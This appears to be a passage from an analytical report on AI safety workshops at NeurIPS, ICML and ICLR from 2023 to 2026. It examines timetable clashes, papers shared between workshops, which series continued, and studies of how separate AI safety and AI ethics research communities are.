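Bengio is also listed as an organizer of a Saturday workshop on neuroscience and AI (NeurIPS, 2024) and a Sunday workshop on climate change (NeurIPS, 2024), so he had a part in four workshops in two days. Senior organizers often leave the running of the day to younger colleagues, which makes it possible to be on two teams at once, but a workshop's best-known organizer may be absent for much of it.

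### The timetable

The hours in the NeurIPS programme are:

| Day | Workshop | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 14 December | Multimodal | 8:15 a.m. – 5:15 p.m. |
| | Pluralistic Alignment | 9:00 a.m. – 5:30 p.m. |
| | SoLaR | 9:15 a.m. – 5:10 p.m. |
| Sunday 15 December | Safe Generative AI | 9:00 a.m. – 5:00 p.m. |
| | Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents | 9:00 a.m. – 5:00 p.m. |
| | Red Teaming GenAI | 9:00 a.m. – 5:30 p.m. |

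Of the nine adjacent workshops, five met on Saturday, including those on adversarial machine learning and algorithmic fairness, and four met on Sunday, including Regulatable ML and Evaluating Evaluations. With these included, someone interested in safety had eight relevant workshops to choose from on Saturday and seven on Sunday.

#### Sessions that clashed

Shortly before 11 a.m. on Saturday, SoLaR held its first short talks by authors. Pluralistic Alignment held its poster session from 10:40 to 11:40, according to NeurIPS's *Poster Session*, and the multimodal workshop presented its selected papers from 10:44 to 12:15, according to NeurIPS's *Oral Presentations*.

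The image-jailbreak paper had talks in two of these sessions on Saturday. SoLaR's own timetable lists its talk at 10:40, and the multimodal programme lists it at 10:45. The talks were ten and fifteen minutes long, so unless a session ran early or late, they overlapped and two of the paper's 16 authors must have presented. The third talk was at 10:55 on Sunday morning.

PAL had only four authors, and its two poster sessions at the core workshops overlapped by 40 minutes because SoLaR's posters started at 11:00. The four could still have covered both by splitting up or going from one poster to the other. They also had Adaptive Foundation Models to attend that day.

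On Saturday afternoon, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke at Pluralistic Alignment from 2:15 to 3:00 (NeurIPS's *Keynote Talk*). Hannah Rose Kirk's SoLaR talk on trials inside the British government ran from 2:20 to 3:00. People interested in how AI affects different groups might well have wanted to hear both.

Sunday's poster sessions were easier to combine. Red Teaming GenAI held its session from noon to 1:50 and Safe Generative AI from 3:00 to 5:00, so a visitor could see both, and an author with a poster at each could present both alone. The talks overlapped much more. Bengio and Max Tegmark spoke at Safe Generative AI from 9:00 to 10:20, while Andy Zou spoke at Red Teaming GenAI from 9:35 to 10:10.

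#### Could the chairs have avoided the clashes?

When six workshops are spread over two days, at least six of the 15 possible pairs must share a day. A split of three and three gives that minimum, so the chairs could have changed which workshops clashed but not reduced the number of clashes.

There are ten ways to split six workshops into two days of three. Each split can be scored by adding up the papers shared by every pair of workshops that meets on the same day, so a lower score means fewer same-day clashes. The actual timetable scores 14 in a range from 10 to 23, and only two splits score lower. This is mainly because SoLaR and the agents workshop, which shared the most papers, met on different days. The chairs couldn't have known about this overlap when they set the dates, because authors had not yet submitted most of the papers.

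The timetable was less convenient when judged by subject. Safe Generative AI and Red Teaming GenAI, the two workshops with the highest score for subject overlap, ran at the same time in different parts of the convention centre.

### What overlap costs and what it buys

The clearest drawback of the overlap was a divided audience. A researcher who studies jailbreaks had good reason to attend both Red Teaming GenAI and Safe Generative AI but could see only part of each. Recordings help with missed talks, but not with missed posters and conversations, which are the main reason to attend in person.

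Repeated papers also use up reviewing and speaking time. The 28 shared papers took 34 more places than they would have if each had appeared at only one workshop. SoLaR promised at least two reviewers per paper, and the NeurIPS chairs had recommended three the year before, so the extra acceptances needed roughly 70 to 100 more reviews, about 9% of the reviews for all the accepted papers. Rejected papers sent to several workshops would add to this, but nobody outside knows how many there were. Repeating a talk matters more than repeating a poster because there are fewer places for talks. The image-jailbreak paper's three talks took three short slots that other authors wanted.

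Submitting a paper to two workshops gives authors more feedback. The SoLaR organizers let authors see their reviews, so someone who also submitted elsewhere could get comments from two sets of reviewers before revising the paper for a conference. At SoLaR, the papers on liability for agents reached lawyers and policy researchers who might have legal objections, and at the agents workshop they reached people who build agents and could point out technical mistakes. The image-jailbreak paper was of interest to specialists in models that handle images and specialists in attacks, and few people would have gone to both the multimodal workshop and Red Teaming GenAI for other reasons.

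The six workshops also had room for far more people than a single workshop would have had. About 345 different papers appeared at them, and the largest workshop, Safe Generative AI, had already run short of time for its 171 posters. The 34 places taken by repeat appearances were a fairly small drawback. Dividing the audience was a larger one, and it would have happened even if every author had submitted to only one workshop.

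### Comparison with ICML 2024

ICML had three core workshops that July, and their subjects overlapped less. The Next Generation of AI Safety organizers built their call around five trends: agents, multimodal models, personalized interaction, sensitive applications and dangerous capabilities. The TiFA organizers listed eight subjects: agents, multimodal models, attacks and defences, honesty, monitoring, unlearning, harmful retraining and scalable oversight. The two workshops shared two of 11 subjects (18%), agents and multimodal models. If dangerous capabilities and harmful retraining count as the same subject, the overlap rises to three of 10 (30%).

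TiFA and Next Generation of AI Safety overlapped more on agents than these numbers suggest. TiFA had a competition track on trustworthy agents, according to ICML, and agents were at the top of the other workshop's list. The third workshop, on human feedback, shared no subject with either, so the average overlap for the three pairs is between 6% and 10%, compared with 34% at NeurIPS.

Part of the gap comes from how organizers wrote their lists. Next Generation of AI Safety listed kinds of systems and uses, while most NeurIPS teams listed kinds of harm, such as bias and privacy leaks, which can happen with almost any system. The ICML workshops might look more alike if their organizers had also listed kinds of harm.

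Possible overlaps also grow faster than the number of workshops, since three workshops make three pairs and six make 15. NeurIPS had no overlap of this kind in 2023, when SoLaR was its only core workshop. ICLR had only two core workshops in 2024, both general, but they met at the same time. A visitor could therefore attend only half of ICLR's core safety programme, compared with a third of the NeurIPS one in Vancouver.

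## Did many workshops divide the field or help it specialize?

Nobody has measured whether the workshops divided people who would otherwise have met. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 found that researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly work separately, but the studies deal mainly with conference papers and preprints. Of the 18 core safety workshops in the 2023 to 2025 programmes, only four are known to have had a later edition.

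### The two arguments

No one appears to have published a complaint about safety workshops in particular. Roytburg and Miller (2025) make the nearest argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, where they blame separate conferences, funders and university departments for keeping safety and ethics researchers apart. They want joint conference tracks, and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write papers together. They praise the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which set out to unite the two fields, but note that even its call for papers puts safety and ethics in separate tracks.

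Groups that share a venue may still work separately. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe events where groups run parallel panels without interacting, or split the work so that one handles fairness and the other alignment. Problems that involve both fields then get little attention, and each side reinvents the other's ideas. If they are right, a single broad workshop could divide people as much as two narrow ones. Even SoLaR had two tracks with separate reviewers, though it divided papers by method.

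Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour joint work on particular shared problems, but they also give reasons for keeping the groups separate. Independent communities can keep their own questions and methods, which a forced synthesis might dilute, and can avoid disputes about values that would take time from research.

Organizers argue for specialized workshops when they explain why their own should exist. The Agents in the Wild team argued that agents act on their own and make irreversible decisions, which standard safety work does not address. The organizers of *The First Workshop on Pluralistic Value Alignment of LLMs (PlurVA-LLM)*, planned for November 2026 at AACL, a language-processing conference in Hengqin, China, wanted a "dedicated venue" for research on differing values. They added a competition in which models make value judgements that fit local standards in China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka,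 partly in Sinhala. A general safety workshop would hardly have had room for such a competition. Contestants could enter by writing prompts, without training a model, which helps newcomers with little computing power.

Organizers also cite the fear of fragmentation as a reason to start new workshops. The organizers of the 2025 workshop on memorization told ICML that a lack of exchange between fields was holding back progress, and offered to connect research on privacy, ethics and security. Such a workshop may bring the three fields together, but it also competes for attendees with existing workshops on privacy or security held the same day.

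### Which series continued, moved or stopped?

The 18 workshops are the 16 in the count plus the two known from San Diego. The last column gives the closest later workshop run under another name, judged by title and description.

| Workshop and first edition | Later editions | Closest later workshop |
|---|---|---|
| RTML, ICLR 2023 | None found | Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models, ICLR 2024 |
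| SoLaR, NeurIPS 2023 | NeurIPS 2024, COLM 2025 | – |
| Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models, ICLR 2024 | None found | Building Trust, ICLR 2025 |
| Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models, ICLR 2024 | ICML 2025 | – |
| Next Generation of AI Safety, ICML 2024 | None found | Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models, ICML 2025 |
| Models of Human Feedback, ICML 2024 | ICML 2025 | – |
| TiFA, ICML 2024 | None found | Principled Design for Trustworthy AI, ICLR 2026 |
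| Red Teaming GenAI, NeurIPS 2024 | None found | Foundations of Language Model Security, NeurIPS 2026 |
| Pluralistic Alignment, NeurIPS 2024 | ICML 2026 | PlurVA-LLM, AACL 2026 |
| Safe Generative AI, NeurIPS 2024 | None found | Principled Design for Trustworthy AI, ICLR 2026 |
| Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents, NeurIPS 2024 | None found | Agents in the Wild, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS 2026 |
| Responsibly Building Multimodal Models, NeurIPS 2024 | None found | Principled Design for Trustworthy AI, ICLR 2026 |
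| Building Trust in LLMs, ICLR 2025 | None found | Principled Design for Trustworthy AI, ICLR 2026 |
| Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment, ICLR 2025 | None found | Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems, NeurIPS 2026 |
| DIG-BUGS, ICML 2025 | None found | Second workshop on memorization, ICML 2026 |
| ResponsibleFM, NeurIPS 2025 | None found | Trustworthy AI for Good, ICML and NeurIPS 2026 |
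| Biosecurity Safeguards, NeurIPS 2025 | None found | – |
| Lock-LLM, NeurIPS 2025 | None found | – |

Of the 12 workshops that began in 2023 or 2024, four came back at least once. None of the six that began in 2025 has come back yet, though they have had only one year. Only Pluralistic Alignment returned on the 2026 programmes of the three conferences. A few of these workshops may have met again in San Diego in 2025 or at a smaller conference.

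Workshops on other subjects returned more often than safety workshops. According to ICLR's descriptions of its 2026 workshops, at least 12 of the 40 are continuing series, including the fourth on remote sensing and the third on data problems for foundation models. Neither of that year's two safety workshops was a repeat. Among the 2025 ICML workshops, two of the five adjacent ones (memorization and technical governance) returned in 2026, but none of the three core ones did.

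It is hard to tell why the core series stopped. The chairs favor new teams and topics, and may have rejected some of the series for that reason. Other organizers may not have applied again, since many are students or early-career researchers who move on. Without a list of rejected proposals, outsiders cannot tell which explanation applies.

#### New teams, familiar subjects

When a workshop series ended, work on its subject usually continued. A similar workshop followed 12 of the 14 series that did not return, though some of the matches are loose. Most of these later workshops seem to have had new teams. The organizers of ICLR's *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* (2026), who work at UC San Diego, Princeton, IBM Research and elsewhere, named TiFA among the earlier workshops and said they would focus on making models trustworthy by design. The workshop lists 144 accepted papers, on subjects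 from watermarking to how well language models that monitor other systems can detect sabotage. Four of the titles mention fairness or social bias.

Agent safety had more continuity. Dawn Song helped organize both the NeurIPS 2024 workshop and Agents in the Wild, which first met in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026. Agents in the Wild was then on the ICML programme in Seoul in July and is due in Sydney in December. Holding three editions in under eight months lets researchers on three continents attend but leaves organizers little time to find new speakers or papers.

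The *Second Pluralistic Alignment Workshop*, at ICML 2026, came almost 19 months after the first. Two of its nine organizers, Maarten Sap and Liwei Jiang, had also helped run SoLaR in 2024, and Kasirzadeh was one of the announced speakers. The workshop invites people from AI safety, political philosophy, social science and human-computer interaction. A workshop on a narrow subject can therefore attract a wider mix of people than a general safety workshop.

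SoLaR kept its mixed programme when it moved to COLM in Montreal. Yulia Tsvetkov spoke on the safety and ethics of health agents, and David Duvenaud on how institutions and states might seek power after artificial general intelligence. The third speaker, Golnoosh Farnadi, helped organize an ICLR 2026 workshop on algorithmic fairness in alignment methods and agents, so fairness researchers were taking up safety topics in a workshop of their own.

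#### Is there still a common forum?

The workshop programmes show the loss of a common forum more clearly than any study does. In both 2024 and 2025, each of the three conferences had at least one core workshop on language-model safety as a whole. In 2026, only ICLR did, with Principled Design for Trustworthy AI, while the core workshops at ICML and NeurIPS all cover narrower subjects. Trustworthy AI for Good, which is on both of those programmes, may turn out to be fairly general, but its title suggests a focus on beneficial uses.

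A researcher who attends only NeurIPS will have no obvious place in 2026 to hear about the whole subject. SoLaR provided one in 2023 and 2024. COLM draws a smaller and more specialized crowd than NeurIPS.

### Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

#### Co-authorship

Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers. By keyword, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 mixed. Of the co-authorship links between researchers, 83.1% were within one field. Random pairing between two groups of these sizes would give about 50%, so researchers had a strong preference for co-authors in their own field.

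The 83.1% probably overstates the separation. Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of the 4,564 authors in their network as mixed, because their papers matched keywords from both fields, but the percentage seems to treat everyone as belonging to one field or leave the mixed authors out. They also found that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stayed within the field. For every link between the fields, that makes 2.77 links within safety and 2.14 within ethics, so the overall share is:

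(2.77 + 2.14) ÷ (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%

The sum matches exactly with only two groups. It also means that roughly a quarter of safety researchers' links and a third of ethics researchers' links went to the other field.

Their finding about intermediaries is weaker. The best-connected 5% of authors were on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the fields. The figure was still 86.4% when the researchers randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels, so it mostly reflects a network in which a few people write with many others. A better sign of separation is that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled.

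#### Citations and arguments

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh asked whether AI ethics and AI safety papers discuss each other's field. They collected 1,775 papers from the ethics conferences AIES and FAccT, going back to 2018, and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how much it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Of the other 163 papers, 72 covered both fields without connecting them much, 59 connected them through a shared problem and 32 attacked the other field's approach.

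Three-quarters of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mentioned the other field. Of the ethics papers that mentioned safety, 5.5% confronted it directly, compared with 0.9% of the safety papers that mentioned ethics.

"Disengaged" suggests a deliberate choice, which the scores can't show. A paper on a faster unlearning algorithm would get a low score even if its authors often talked with ethicists. The labels were also hard to apply. On a checked sample, agreement between the researchers and the model was only moderate (0.48 and 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores.

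Of the 59 papers that connected the two fields, about 31% dealt with moral reasoning, 25% with learning people's preferences, and none with robustness against attacks. Moral reasoning and preference learning each accounted for about 10% of the disengaged papers. A workshop on pluralistic alignment is therefore much more likely to bring the fields together than one on red teaming.

#### Where each field publishes

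*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 main-programme papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers, at 6.0%. The sharpest rise was from 160 papers in 2023 to 580 in 2024, when the number of core safety workshops rose from two to eleven. The workshops grew while main-programme safety research was also growing, which makes it less likely that they merely drew people away from a common forum.

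About 97% of the safety papers appeared at machine-learning and language conferences, but so did 66% of the ethics papers. The two fields mostly publish at the same large conferences, so separate venues cannot fully explain the divide.

Silva and Oduro are mainly concerned with who gets left out. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. They acknowledge that this is partly because their definition classed most work on social bias as ethics. They therefore checked how all 254 papers centred on race, in any field, described the harm, and only three used the language of safety. They read only titles and abstracts, so they would have missed discussions later in a paper.

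The same data give some support for specialized workshops. In six years of main-programme papers, Silva and Oduro found one mainly about biological risk, two about controlling untrusted models and 14 about scheming and deception. The December 2025 biosecurity workshop alone had six short talks on its subject. When the main programmes include few papers on a subject, a workshop may be the only place at these conferences where specialists can find one another.

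#### Do the studies say anything about workshops?

The three studies provide very little direct evidence about workshops. Silva and Oduro covered only main-programme papers. Roytburg and Miller included workshops that published formal proceedings, which the safety workshops normally did not. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not analyse workshop papers separately, though some of the safety preprints they studied may also have been workshop papers.

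Roytburg and Miller's network also excludes anyone with only one paper in the collection, which removes 78% of the authors. That is sensible for studying established researchers, but it leaves out most newcomers, whom small workshops are supposed to help. Their 83.1% figure covers all six years together, so it cannot show whether the separation grew or shrank when the number of workshops jumped in 2024.

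### Conferences that have outgrown their buildings

The question about safety workshops is part of a larger debate about the size of AI conferences. In *Position: The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!*, Nuo Chen, Moming Duan and colleagues (2025) noted that the Vancouver Convention Centre holds about 18,000 people and that NeurIPS had to run a lottery in 2024 for people without a paper to present. They estimated that flights by first authors alone produced 8,254 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, more than the city of Vancouver emits in a day. *Position: Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) adds that conferences usually guarantee accepted authors a place to present in person, so venue size limits how many papers they can accept.

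Nuo Chen and colleagues want to separate peer review from in-person meetings. A global system would review papers all year, authors would present at a regional event of their choice, and online channels would connect people working on the same topic. They give the size of the regional events as 50 to 200 people in one passage and 500 to 1,500 in another. The smaller size is close to that of a traditional workshop, where people can get to know one another, while the larger is that of a conference.

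Workshops group researchers by subject, but Nuo Chen and colleagues' plan would group them by region. A specialist in deception by AI systems might meet many nearby researchers at a regional event but few who work on deception. Online channels would have to replace the day these specialists now spend together at workshops, and Chen and colleagues give no evidence that they could.

NeurIPS now divides people in both ways. Its 2026 workshops are in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta, and all three cities will hold workshops on 12 December. Two of the four core safety workshops are in Sydney, one is in Paris and one is in Atlanta. NeurIPS also put one workshop on AI privacy in Sydney and another in Paris. In Vancouver in 2024, visitors could walk between workshops or meet people from other workshops at lunch. NeurIPS gave nearly every team the city it asked for, so the arrangement reflects the organizers'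 preferences. Many people will also have shorter journeys, although Nuo Chen and colleagues warned that one site of a divided conference could gain more prestige than the others.

The six safety workshops at NeurIPS 2024 had far too many papers between them to fit into one single-day workshop. Workshops on other popular subjects have already outgrown the medium-sized audience the chairs wanted. According to ICLR, the first workshop on world models (systems that learn to predict their surroundings) drew more than 1,500 participants in 2025.

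The debate is now a workshop subject. The Atlanta programme includes AI-Native Academia, which covers authorship, peer review and how to run conferences when researchers use AI.

### What would count as evidence of fragmentation?

A large number of workshops is not evidence of fragmentation, because a growing field needs more rooms. Low overlap in papers is not enough either, since authors normally present a result once. Better evidence would follow the same people over several years:

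- **Attendance.** If people who used to attend both safety and ethics sessions increasingly chose one, and did so more where the programme forced a choice, the workshops would be a plausible cause.
- **Citations.** Papers at one workshop might stop citing relevant work from another, beyond what a difference in subject would explain.
- **Duplicated work.** Teams might publish the same result without knowing about each other. The memorization organizers warned that fragmentation between fields can lead to this.
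- **Co-authorship by year.** A study could repeat Roytburg and Miller's analysis with workshop papers included, and compare the years before and after 2024.

To test whether the workshops helped the field specialize, researchers could also count first-time authors at each one and check how many later published in the field or wrote with someone they met there. Nobody appears to have published either kind of analysis for the safety workshops. The closest is the comparison of shared papers at NeurIPS 2024, which covers only one year.

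OpenReview already holds the accepted papers and their authors' names, so the citation and co-authorship studies need mainly time and money. Attendance is harder to study, but conferences have some data on it. The organizers of a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on time series reported more than 500 participants and about 1,000 people who had registered interest through the conference app. If the app keeps each person's choices, NeurIPS could count how many people marked both SoLaR and the fairness workshop, which met on the same Saturday, and publish the totals without naming anyone.
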